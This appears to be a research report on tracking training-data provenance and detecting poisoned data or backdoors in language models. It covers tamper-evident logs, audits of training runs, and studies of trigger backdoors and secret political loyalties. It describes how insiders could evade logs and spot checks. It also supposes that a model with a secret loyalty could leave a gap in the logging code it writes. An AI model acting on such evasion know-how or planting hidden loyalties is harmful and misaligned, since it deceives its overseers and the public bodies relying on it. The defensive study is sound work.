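For this kind of training, the record has to identify the teacher used for each answer. In the first round of merging, NVIDIA sent 35% of prompts to a specialist in agent tasks, 25% to one in reasoning, 20% to one in conversation and 15% to one in using image tools. The remaining 5% went to a frozen copy of the student. If an investigator later found that someone had poisoned the conversation specialist, they could tell from these figures that it had guided the student on a fifth of that round's prompts.

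Forethought warns that an attacker who could read a model's weights partway through training might fine-tune a copy to be secretly loyal, measure how the copy's weights differed from the original's, and search for innocent-looking data that would push the original in the same direction. Nobody appears to have done this. Forethought suggests that vendors add data generated midway through training only if they have tracked and vetted its origin. Reinforcement learning generates such data constantly, so vendors would have to automate the check, for example by rejecting any answer that lacked a signed entry from the software that produced it.

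### Models built on someone else's weights

Many companies start with a model another company has trained. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American firms' use of Chinese models with downloadable weights. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the report's examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs consider the practice a security risk and want to keep these models out of federal contract work.

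The company's provenance record is limited because it starts with a finished model file. The company can log the file's name, version, source, download date and hash, but nobody could tell from these what went into the original model, and later fine-tuning might leave a backdoor in place. The same is true of American weights whose developer keeps the training data private.

A ban on Chinese weights would also miss some Chinese influence. NVIDIA built Nemotron 3.5 Super from its own earlier model, but Chinese models generated some of its fine-tuning answers and graded some of its reinforcement learning. Those answers may be good, but to find out about them, a buyer would have to ask which models generated and graded the training data, as well as which weights the vendor started from.

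Suppose a ministry bought an office assistant made with Mehta and Chen's tool-use adapter. Its lineage would include Surge AI's tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's scores and Nemotron 3.5 Super. It would also include the models NVIDIA used to make Nemotron 3.5 Super: the older Nemotron it started from, the larger one it used as a teacher, and Kimi K3. The ministry probably couldn't trace the lineage past Kimi K3 and GPT-6.1 Sol, since developers rarely publish the training data of models like these. The record should list that data as "unknown" so that the ministry can see how much of the lineage is missing.

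Even a model's immediate parent can be ambiguous. Mehta and Chen trained through Tinker, a service that ran Nemotron 3.5 Super for them. Two of their adapters used an early-access deployment of the model and the other three used the standard one, so they compared each adapter with the original on the same deployment. A customer of such a service may be unable to hash the weights, so the service would have to sign a statement identifying the weights file it used.

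### What contractors could prove

Mehta and Chen's datasets also illustrate how much a vendor can hand over to a contractor. Surge AI's experts wrote the requests and the marking criteria, so a vendor that bought the whole package would be relying on one firm for both the tasks and the definition of a good answer. Banerjee and Aarne leave open what a supplier's chain of custody should contain. A contractor could reasonably provide:

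- a code for everyone who wrote, edited or reviewed each item, with the real names held by the contractor
- the dated drafts of each task and its marking criteria
- the instructions that workers received
- the name of any AI model that workers used
- the items that reviewers rejected, with reasons
- the names of any subcontractors
- a signed manifest, which the vendor checks when the files arrive

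The codes would let an investigator find everything one person had written without giving the vendor's staff a list of raters to approach or bribe. But neither the codes nor the signed manifest would show that a foreign intelligence service was paying one of the experts.

Duplicate work is a better check for bias. The contractor could give the same pair of answers to three raters who don't know each other and keep all three choices. A rater who favoured a particular government would probably agree with the others about recipes and spreadsheets but disagree about that government. If the contractor's managers were involved in the bias, the vendor would need a second firm to rate some of the same answers. The vendor could afford to have every problem in a set of 2,847 rechecked. For millions of ratings it would have to take a sample, which it should choose itself without telling the contractor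 which items are included.

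## Tamper-evident logs and data that never enters them

The records described so far would normally sit on the vendor's computers, where anyone with enough access could change them. An engineer who had slipped poisoned conversations into a fine-tuning set could later edit the manifest to match. With a tamper-evident log, anyone who holds an earlier fingerprint of the log can detect such edits. But an engineer can also train a model on data that nobody logged, and the log won't show it.

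### Hash chains and Merkle trees

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If a vendor logs four documents and someone later changes the second, the hashes of the second, third and fourth entries change. A ministry that kept the original hash of the fourth entry would notice the difference.

Long chains are slow to check. To confirm that the second document was in the log, the ministry would have to recompute every link after it, and a frontier vendor might log 87 billion documents. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the version that public logs of website certificates use. For four documents, the steps are:

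- hash each document to get A, B, C and D
- hash A and B together to get AB, and C and D together to get CD
- hash AB and CD together to get the root

If someone changes a comma in document 3, C changes, which changes CD, which changes the root. A, B and AB stay the same. The root is usually 32 bytes long, however many documents the tree contains.

The ministry can check that document 3 is in the log without seeing the other three. The vendor sends it D and AB, which form an inclusion proof. The ministry hashes document 3 to get C, combines C with D to get CD, and combines AB with CD. If the result matches the root it already holds, document 3 was in the log when the vendor issued that root. To fake this, the vendor would have to find different text that led to the same root, and nobody knows a practical way to do that with a modern hash.

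Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. For 87 billion documents, the proof needs about 37 hashes, or 1.2 kilobytes. With a plain manifest listing the same documents, the ministry would need all 2.8 terabytes of document hashes to check one of them.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the log held documents 1 and 2 on Monday, so its root was AB, and by Friday it held documents 1 to 4. The vendor sends CD, the hash covering documents 3 and 4. The ministry combines Monday's root with CD, and if the result is Friday's root, documents 1 and 2 are still there, unchanged and in the same order. If someone had edited document 1 on Wednesday, the vendor could not find a value of CD that gave the right result. For 87 billion documents, this proof needs at most 38 hashes.

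### Why outsiders must hold earlier roots

A vendor that holds the only copy of the old root can change document 3, rebuild the tree and present the new root as the original. So someone outside the vendor's control has to keep the earlier roots. A year of daily roots takes up less than 12 kilobytes. The vendor should issue roots often, because an engineer can alter the morning's entries unnoticed if the next root isn't due until the evening.

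A dishonest vendor could also keep two versions of the log and show each customer a different root. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Outside witnesses reduce the need for trust by comparing the roots they receive. In newer designs for website certificate logs, other parties check each version of the log and countersign it.

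Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs run by several independent organisations, shows how such logs work in practice. The logs record certificates, which are signed statements from certification authorities that a website is genuine. The system was a response to a 2011 attack in which hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. Many browsers now reject a certificate without signed receipts from at least two logs. If a log has issued a receipt and later can't produce an inclusion proof, that is evidence of misconduct.

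The system still depends on people reading the logs. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes twelve certificates that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued for one of Cloudflare's internet addresses without permission. Fina said they were for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused them. All twelve were in public logs, the first from February 2024, but Cloudflare didn't respond until September 2025. Cloudflare runs logs and offers customers a service that alerts them to unauthorized certificates. But its own alerts didn't cover that kind of certificate, it had too many certificates to review by hand, and it initially misjudged two outside reports.

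Training data would be harder to monitor than certificates. Once Cloudflare looked, it could tell that the certificates were wrong because it knew it hadn't ordered them. Nobody has a similar record of which documents should be in a web crawl.

Browsers also give certification authorities a strong reason to log every certificate, because an unlogged one is nearly useless on the web. A training program, however, will accept any text, logged or not. A vendor could make the program reject documents that lack an inclusion proof, but an engineer who can edit the program can remove that check.

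### Five cases

Suppose a vendor logs a million fine-tuning conversations on Monday, gives the log's root hash to a ministry, and starts training on Friday. Someone wants the model trained on 300 poisoned conversations, or wants to hide that it was.

| What happens | Does the log expose it? | Why? |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer alters 300 conversations on Wednesday | Yes, if someone rehashes the files | The new hashes don't lead to Monday's root |
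| An engineer deletes 300 conversations after logging | Yes | Removing the entries changes the root, and removing only the files leaves hashes with no text |
| A contractor poisons 300 conversations before delivery | No | Monday's root already covers the poisoned text |
| An engineer with permission to add data writes 300 poisoned conversations and logs them | No, but the entries name the engineer | The entries are accurate |
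| An engineer trains the model on 300 extra conversations that nobody logged | No | The log contains no trace of them |

To catch alterations, the vendor should rehash the files as the training program reads them. If it rehashes them only the night before training, an engineer could swap the text in the computer's memory the next day. The stored files would still match the log, but the model would have been trained on unlogged text.

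An insider might delete conversations after training to destroy evidence. Investigators could then see which conversations were missing and who had supplied them, but they would need a backup to recover the text because it can't be reconstructed from its hash. A gap isn't proof of wrongdoing, since vendors sometimes have to delete data, for example when an author withdraws permission. Vendors should log each deletion with a reason.

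Finding conversations that a contractor poisoned before delivery would require screening. The log at least prevents the contractor from replacing them with clean versions if suspicion arises later.

An engineer who logs poisoned data under their own name takes a personal risk. That risk might deter someone who fears prosecution, but it would do little to stop a foreign agent who plans to leave the country or someone using a colleague's stolen account.

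Unlogged conversations are the biggest problem, because the log's inclusion and consistency proofs would still pass without them. To find them, an auditor would have to compare the log with the data used in the training run.

### Checking a model against its declared data

The auditor can't compare the model with a known hash during training because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, the weights change with every update. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for training data, describes how a developer could train a model on privately scraped data, continue training it on the trust's data and declare only the latter.

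*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests using proof-of-learning, a 2021 method designed to show who had trained a model. The developer saves the settings, the order of the data and a series of checkpoints. An auditor starts from one checkpoint, trains on the declared batches and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint. The auditor repeats only a few segments, because repeating them all would take as much computation as the original run. Other researchers soon found ways to cheat, such as choosing convenient starting weights or designing data that pushed the model towards a chosen result.

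Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed a stricter version. The developer first hashes every document, then hashes those results together with a number *r* of its choice:

seed = H(H(document 1), H(document 2), …, H(document *n*), *r*)

This seed determines the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one comma in one document produces a different seed and a completely different order. A developer therefore can't train on one dataset and afterwards invent another that fits the same checkpoints.

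The auditor then looks for traces of the declared documents in each checkpoint. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it hasn't seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. Choi and colleagues measure it using the model's loss, which is higher when its predictions are worse:

memorisation = average loss on unseen documents − loss on this document

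A declared document's memorisation is the average loss on unseen documents minus the loss on that document, so losses of 3.2 and 3.0 give a memorisation of 0.2. On average, memorisation should peak at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the document. Testing 1% of the documents is enough, and takes about 1.3% as much compute as training the model. If a segment of the training run looks suspicious, the auditor retrains it.

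Choi and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. When they joined two different runs together, traces of the earlier documents ended abruptly at the join. They could also tell when training had skipped as little as 5% of the declared documents in a segment.

Extra data was harder to detect. The memorisation test missed it, because an auditor can't test for documents that nobody has declared. However, the weights changed more than usual in the affected segment, and retraining that segment on the declared data gave a clearly different result.

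The smallest addition Choi and colleagues tested was 5% of a segment, or roughly 25 million tokens. The 250 documents that planted a simple backdoor in other experiments would contain only about 290,000 tokens, or 85 times fewer. They acknowledge that their protocol can miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments, and that it can't yet detect inserted backdoors. The protocol also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the developer would need all the data before training to compute the seed.

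### Training runs that don't repeat exactly

Small additions of unlogged data are hard to find partly because an auditor who reruns the training won't get exactly the same weights even if nothing was added. Computers round as they add, so the order of the numbers matters. Rounding to three significant figures, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 is 100 if you add from left to right, but 101 if you add the two small numbers first. Different chips add millions of numbers in different orders. The auditor therefore has to allow for some difference in the weights, and an attacker can try to stay within that allowance.

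*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) proposes a way to remove differences in training results between types of hardware. The developer trains at higher precision and records how the computer rounded the results, so that an auditor with different hardware can reproduce them. Training takes longer, and the auditor never uses most of the stored rounding records. The method had not yet been adapted to training across many machines, which a frontier run requires.

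In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) instead measured how much honest training runs differ. They repeated training on ten types of GPU and compared the gradients, which determine how each update changes the weights. Their audit rejects anything outside the normal range of differences. It wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of honest segments, even when the range came from different data or hardware.

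Su and colleagues then simulated an attacker who nudged the model slightly towards a chosen wrong answer at each update while staying within the audit's limits. With no audit, the attack worked on 86% of targets in Qwen3-4B, a small language model. A memorisation test based on Choi and colleagues' work didn't reduce that figure, though Su and colleagues left out the retraining that the full protocol uses. Proof-of-learning blocked the attack when the auditor checked the weights after every update. When checkpoints were 400 updates apart, 31% of attacks succeeded; at 2,000 updates apart, all succeeded. OVIG blocked every attack at every interval tested.

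This suggests that the usual checkpoint every thousand updates or so may not be enough for a simple comparison of weights. It is less clear how OVIG would perform at frontier scale, since Su and colleagues measured its overhead while fine-tuning only about 25 million parameters.

OVIG also checks only a random sample of segments. Auditing 5% of them, with checkpoints 2,000 updates apart, added about 14% to the computation required. If an attacker poisoned one segment, the audit would miss it 95% of the time. Su and colleagues propose that the company doing the training pay a deposit, which it would lose if caught cheating. By their formula, if the audit never rejected honest work and cheating saved no computing costs, the deposit plus the fee for the job would have to exceed 19 times what the attack was worth to the company. A deposit might deter a contractor trying to save on electricity,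 but if a state wanted influence over another country's ministries, the sum required could be unreasonably large.

### Replaying a random sample of updates

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes the most practical check so far. For every update during training, the software adds an entry to a signed hash chain, with fingerprints of the data batch and of the weights before and after. It then replays about 1% of the updates. It chooses them only after recording the results, so an engineer can't know in advance which updates are safe to tamper with.

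The replay uses the same compiled program as the original run, which avoids most of the rounding problem. An auditor can also use the fingerprints to check whether a particular passage was in the training data, and could compare them with the vendor's log to find training text that nobody had logged.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with up to 2 billion parameters. It increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11% for the largest model on two GPUs. When they spread undeclared data evenly over a run, in amounts that earlier research had found effective for poisoning, they detected it almost every time.

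A careful attacker would put the data in as few updates as possible. If the software replays a share *p* of updates and *k* of them contain undeclared data, the chance of replaying at least one of those is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*:

| Updates with undeclared data | Chance of detection if 1% are replayed | Chance of detection if 5% are replayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |
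| 250 | 92% | Over 99.9% |

All 250 poisoned documents would fit into a single update even in Choi and colleagues' small GPT-2 run. It is unclear whether a backdoor from a single update would last to the end of a long pretraining run. An attacker would probably do better to insert the documents near the end of training or during fine-tuning, when less training remains that could erase the backdoor. Because fine-tuning stages are short, a vendor could replay every update in them, which would roughly double the computation those stages require.

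The system's weak point is the program that signs the entries. It runs on the trainer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that nobody can forge or modify it. That assumption seems reasonable for the system's main purpose, which is to let researchers trust each other's published results. But a vendor's chief executive or a foreign intelligence service could put much more effort into tampering with the program. Running it on attested hardware would make tampering harder.

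An attacker could also fine-tune the model on poisoned data after the recorded run ends. To rule this out, the buyer needs to confirm that the weights of the model in use match the signed weights at the end of the record.

### Mathematical proofs and network taps

A zero-knowledge proof, which lets a vendor prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data, could in principle avoid the problem of sampling. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), existing systems can prove that each update used the weights and data the vendor had committed to in advance, then combine the proofs into one certificate for the whole run. A vendor that trained on undeclared data in even one update couldn't produce a valid certificate.

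Verifying such a proof takes little computation, but producing it takes a great deal. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a single update for a model with 5 trillion parameters would take almost six days, and a run of 100,000 updates would take about 1,600 years. Dedicated hardware and many machines in parallel would reduce this. Researchers have sketched designs for frontier models, but no vendor could use the method routinely today. Fine-tuning a small adapter is a more realistic place to start, because most of the model stays fixed.

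Some proofs that need less computation cover less than their name suggests. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a "proof of training" for language models in which the vendor proves that its committed weights achieve a certain score on a chosen set of texts. This takes far less computation because the proof doesn't cover the individual training updates. But a model that had also trained on 300 undeclared conversations could achieve the same score, so a ministry worried about poisoned data would learn almost nothing from the proof.

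*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests recording the data outside the vendor's software. Devices attached to the cables between servers would save random samples of what goes into and comes out of the AI chips. An inspector could then repeat parts of the work and check that the servers had run only the declared code. An engineer who edited the training program to add text would still have to send that text past the devices. Both the vendor and the inspector would have to be able to trust the devices, and because the devices save only samples, they could easily miss one poisoned batch.

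### Davidson's case for tracking everything

The best case for logging all training data comes from a research note that Tom Davidson wrote for Forethought in January 2026. It compares three sets of protections that an AI company might have:

| Protection | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of the finished model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prevention of model swaps | Yes | Yes | No |
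| Tamper-proof tracking of all training data | Yes | No | No |

Davidson suspects that frontier companies are still on Plan C, under which a model swap may be easier than poisoning the training data.

Under Plan B, the attacker has to tamper with training but can use any data, because no reviewer would see it. They might train the model to obey a secret password, using examples that would alarm any reviewer. The auditors would have to discover the behaviour without knowing the password.

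Davidson suggests that the company could train several passwords of its own into the model and then train them all out, in the hope that the attacker's password disappears too. Davidson also suggests that auditors could test for a particular loyalty, such as one to President Macron.

Plan A stops the attacker from using untracked data. Every poisoned example has to go through the company's filters, and the company keeps a copy. If the filters miss one, auditors can still use the saved data to decide what to test for. The attacker therefore needs data that can plant a loyalty while looking ordinary to everyone who inspects it before or after training. Davidson thinks this gives the defenders a strong advantage.

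Davidson guessed that tests of a model's answers could probably catch a secret loyalty in today's models. Lamerton and Roger later trained a narrow loyalty into small models and largely failed to detect it with such tests. If audits of the finished model are weaker than Davidson assumed, Plans B and C offer less protection, and saved training data becomes more valuable.

But Plan A assumes that the company can track *all* its data, and no published method can yet confirm this for a frontier model. Liu and Sharma's system comes closest, but they have tested it only on models thousands of times smaller than a 5-trillion-parameter one. Reinforcement learning data also keeps growing during the run. A company that tracked 99.9% of its data could still easily miss a few hundred documents.

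The plan also assumes the company is trying to defend itself. Davidson considers attacks by outside hackers, employees, misaligned AI systems and combinations of these. Against a chief executive who controls the records, a Merkle tree would help only if outsiders held the earlier roots and could compare the log with the training run.

Davidson thinks companies will more likely than not have adopted Plan A by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, because capable AI will have sped up the engineering. But the same AI might then be writing the logging software, and a model with a secret loyalty might deliberately leave a gap in it. The company would therefore need people, or at least unrelated models, to check that code carefully.

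Davidson calls the note rough and doesn't treat Plan A as certain. It recommends putting about 55% of additional research effort into Plan B, 40% into Plan A and 5% into Plan C. Plan B gets the largest share because companies may have to rely on it if superhuman AI arrives within a few years. The Plan A research would mostly test whether defenders can recognise poisoned data once they have all of it. In the proposed experiments, one team tries to get poisoned data past the other's filters and audits, starting with data meant to plant a password that removes a model's guardrails. If the attackers fail, they get more help, such as practising against the filters or looking inside the model during training.

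## Whether a small poisoned insertion can be found in logged data

Suppose a vendor's log is complete, and 250 of the documents in it are poisoned. Their hashes match and their dates and addresses are accurate, but an inspector still has to tell them apart from the rest. How hard that is depends on how much ordinary data surrounds them and whether they look different from it.

### How few documents a backdoor needs

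The figure of 250 comes from a single set of experiments. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. These documents were meant to make a model write gibberish whenever it saw a certain trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

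The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poison made up about one token in 620,000 of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

If an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents, a bigger web crawl offers no extra protection and makes the poison harder to find. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models fairly safe because 0.1% of a web crawl is far more text than most attackers could plant.

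Souly and colleagues found a similar result in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

These experiments tested a crude behaviour, writing gibberish, chosen partly because it is easy to measure during pretraining. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they trained a model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the behaviour.

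The researchers also put the poisoned documents straight into the training data. Documents planted on the open web would first have to pass a vendor's filters, and a page that ends in several hundred random tokens would probably fail a quality check. The experiment therefore measured how few poisoned documents need to be in the training data, and an outsider might have to plant many more than 250 for that many to get through.

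The experiments are also limited by model size. Banerjee and Aarne's example model, with 5 trillion parameters, is nearly 400 times as large as the biggest model tested, and its training data is larger by a similar factor. The number of poisoned documents needed hardly changed across a 20-fold range of model sizes, which is some reason to expect it to stay low, but the figure of 250 documents has not been tested at frontier scale.

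The model needed more poisoned examples when they were packed densely into a few batches, which helps defenders. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model has to be updated on poisoned data a certain number of separate times. If so, an attacker who put all the poison into a single update, to reduce the chance that a spot check would replay it, might fail to implant the backdoor.

### Why a loyalty may need more

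A model that quietly favours someone is more dangerous to a ministry than one that writes gibberish. The best evidence on how much data it takes to create such a model comes from Lamerton and Roger, who trained both a fixed-trigger backdoor and a narrow loyalty to a politician into the same 7-billion-parameter model.

The backdoor made the model declare its love for the politician whenever the user typed a particular odd sentence. The model started to learn this after about 640 training examples and did it every time by 896. It needed the full file of about 60,000 conversations to learn the loyalty, which required it to judge both the user's views and whom they would help.

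That is more than a 60-fold difference, but 60,000 is what one recipe took, and a better-resourced attacker might write more effective examples. An inspector would see the file's many refusals as good behaviour, but they taught the model when to hold back. A model trained without them also encouraged extreme acts for other politicians in 19% of test conversations, so an attacker who leaves them out gets a loyalty that is easier to notice.

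Lamerton and Roger then added ordinary conversations until poisoned examples made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the data, while keeping the number of times the model saw a poisoned example at about 48,000. The loyalty worked in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of test conversations respectively. Those differences are within the margin of error, so here too the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share.

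These results suggest that a broad loyalty is harder to hide in the data than a simple backdoor. However, no one has tested whether a loyalty can be planted during pretraining, or measured how many web pages that would take. An attacker could also plant a narrower trigger that unlocks a slanted answer on one subject. This might need only a few hundred examples and still be very useful to a foreign ministry.

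### When clean data makes poison work

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where clean data strengthens the effect of poisoned data. Vendors would expect clean data to weaken that effect or leave it unchanged.

Researchers told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A fresh copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Extra training steps did not explain the change, because training for just as long on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone had no effect.

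Clarke and colleagues also found the effect with plain facts, so it is not limited to subliminal learning, in which number lists can carry hidden traits between copies of the same model. They trained Qwen3-8B on bird names that went out of use after the 1830s, again for a user called Michael. Adding current bird names for other users raised the share of answers to Michael that sounded like a 19th-century person from 8.1% to 71.9%.

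Their explanation is that in the poisoned lists, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael) always appear together. The model could link German to either one, but it links German to the task because that is easier. This link has no effect in ordinary conversation, where nobody is asking for numbers. The clean lists contain the task without German, so the model has to link German to the name instead.

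Clarke and colleagues express this as a simple statistical model. The share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. q ranges from 0, if the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, if the clean examples differ only in lacking the trigger and the trait. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 closely matched poisoned examples, L is 3% with no clean data and 76% with 100,000 clean examples. The constants were picked to illustrate the shape of the curve, so the closeness to the measured 72% means little. The formula also leaves out some of what Clarke and colleagues observed, such as a model that learned the trait from a very large amount of poisoned data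 alone.

When a vendor buys fine-tuning data from several contractors, a small test model trained on one poisoned delivery could behave normally. The same delivery could still plant a backdoor once the vendor mixes it with similar work from other contractors. The vendor should therefore test deliveries in the mixture it plans to use and repeat the test whenever the mixture changes.

With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B began to learn the backdoor from about 500 poisoned ones, an amount small enough to worry about. But Clarke and colleagues tested language models only in fine-tuning and only up to 8 billion parameters. The clean data usually had to resemble the poison closely to have much effect, and general instruction data had little or no effect in most of the experiments.

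They suggest, but haven't tested, removing anything in the text that identifies its source, such as a template that only one contractor uses, because it could become a trigger. A good provenance record would make this easier, since a vendor could keep the contractor's name in the record, where investigators need it, and out of the text the model reads.

### The arithmetic of a search

The frontier model in Banerjee and Aarne's example trains on about 87 billion documents of 1,150 tokens each. If 250 of them are poisoned, that is about one document in 348 million.

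An inspector could run an automated screen over the whole log. Even a very good screen, one that caught every poisoned document and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless ones, would flag 87 million harmless documents along with the 250 poisoned ones. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about three and a half minutes for each, so checking them all would take 2,500 people a full year.

The inspector could instead read a random sample. If k of N documents are poisoned, the chance that a sample of n contains none of them is roughly (1 − k/N)^n. For a 95% chance of including at least one, n must be about 3N/k. With 250 poisoned documents among 87 billion, that is about a billion documents.

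Both sums look completely different for a fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples:

| | Pretraining, 250 poisoned | Pretraining, 60,000 poisoned | Fine-tuning, 250 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total documents or examples | 87 billion | 87 billion | 100,000 |
| Poisoned share | 1 in 348 million | 1 in 1.45 million | 1 in 400 |
| Harmless items flagged at 0.1% false alarms | 87 million | 87 million | 100 |
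| Harmless items flagged for each poisoned one | 348,000 | 1,450 | 0.4 |
| Random sample with a 95% chance of including poison | 1 billion | 4.3 million | 1,200 |

In the fine-tuning set, most of the examples flagged by a screen that caught every poisoned example would be poisoned, and one person could read the whole random sample in a couple of weeks. The middle column uses the number of conversations in Lamerton and Roger's loyalty experiment and assumes, without a test, that a similar number of web pages would work. Even with that many poisoned pages, false alarms would outnumber them by more than a thousand to one. In a fine-tuning set, 60,000 poisoned examples would be most of the data.

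The sample sizes are also large enough only if the reader recognises every poisoned example on sight. A reader who noticed only one in ten would need a fine-tuning sample ten times as large, or about 12,000 examples.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) also points out that when attacks on the document collections that chatbots search are rare, false alerts outnumber real ones unless the false-alarm rate is extremely low.

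False alarms are a smaller problem for a vendor that only wants to clean its data. It can delete all 87 million flagged documents without reading them and lose a thousandth of the crawl. Vendors already discard far more for quality reasons. The loss becomes serious when the screen is less accurate. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a poison filter for paired images and text that wrongly removed 5% to 10% of clean data from single sources and 20% from a mixed collection. Losing 5% of a crawl of 87 billion documents would mean losing more than 4 billion.

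Computing power isn't the main obstacle either. A model does about two calculations per parameter for each token it reads, and about six for each token it trains on. A screening model with 5 billion parameters could therefore read the entire crawl using about 1/3,000 of the computation needed to train the 5-trillion-parameter model.

Vendors have no filter that reliably catches the poison. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a filter removed 99.9% of it, an attacker who needed 250 documents to survive would have to plant about 250,000, or 287 million tokens, which is only 0.00029% of the crawl. They take this as evidence that even extraordinarily accurate filters aren't enough. That seems too pessimistic if the attacker is an outsider with limited means, since 250,000 varied pages are much harder to write, host and keep from looking alike than 250. It may be about right if the attacker is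 a state that can use language models to write the pages. Probably no current filter removes 99.9% of poison designed to look ordinary.

### What screens catch today

The filters that developers use on web data mostly look for spam, broken text and duplicates. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested them on material that opponents of AI already publish to damage models. One service, Poison Fountain, generates text and code with deliberate errors, and website owners can serve its output to AI companies' crawlers. When the researchers checked a sample of its code by hand, 66.5% had invented or misused functions, false facts or broken logic. But 93.6% of the service's code passed the public filters used for a well-known coding dataset, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub.

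The researchers conclude that such filters keep documents because of their format and don't check whether the content is correct. Another type of tool traps crawlers in endless generated pages. Adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph of its text raised the share that passed the filters from 16.4% to 91.9%.

Zhang and colleagues found 564 different documents from anti-AI tools in Common Crawl, and one in FineWeb, a filtered dataset that developers use for pretraining. Although that is more than 250, the documents are unlikely to have planted a backdoor because they contain unrelated errors and meaningless text meant to waste crawlers' time, with no common trigger. Their presence does show that outsiders can get text they control into a standard source of training data.

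A language model can read for meaning, which ordinary filters don't. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, rate 100 randomly chosen conversations from each of their diluted datasets on a scale of 1 to 5 for how concerning they were as training data:

| Poisoned share of the dataset | Conversations given the top rating | How many of those were poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
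| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Audits of the finished models did much worse. As with the undiluted models, questioning revealed nothing unless the auditor knew the politician's name, and even then the best result was 3%. An AI agent that audited the models by holding whole conversations with them triggered the loyalty in only 3 of 300 attempts. Lamerton and Roger conclude that dataset monitoring is a primary line of defence, and add that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation.

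That is true when one flagged conversation in three is poisoned. But the monitor gave its top rating to 2% of the harmless conversations it read, whatever the share of poison. The sample was small, so the real false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. At 2%, the monitor would flag about 1.7 billion harmless documents in a crawl of 87 billion. If it also caught 40% of the poison, as it did in the first dataset, the flagged documents would include 100 poisoned ones. An investigator who opened one flagged document a minute, day and night, could expect to take more than 30 years to find the first poisoned one.

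The monitor's task was also fairly easy, because the poisoned conversations showed an assistant encouraging a user towards violence or sabotage, which any careful reader would find alarming. A monitor would have much less to notice if the loyalty were built from slightly favourable summaries of one country's energy policy. A stronger model would probably do better than Claude Haiku 4.5, but its advantage would be smaller if no example looked odd on its own.

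Language models also have trouble spotting errors in text that reads well. Three people checked Poison Fountain's output for defects, and their agreement was 0.92 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same instructions, the models' agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57.

Screening can fail even on a small dataset, where poison should be easier to find. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless mathematics problems, about 2% of the total. The test used three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most versions of these screens found none of the poison, because it looked like ordinary mathematics problems with ordinary answers.

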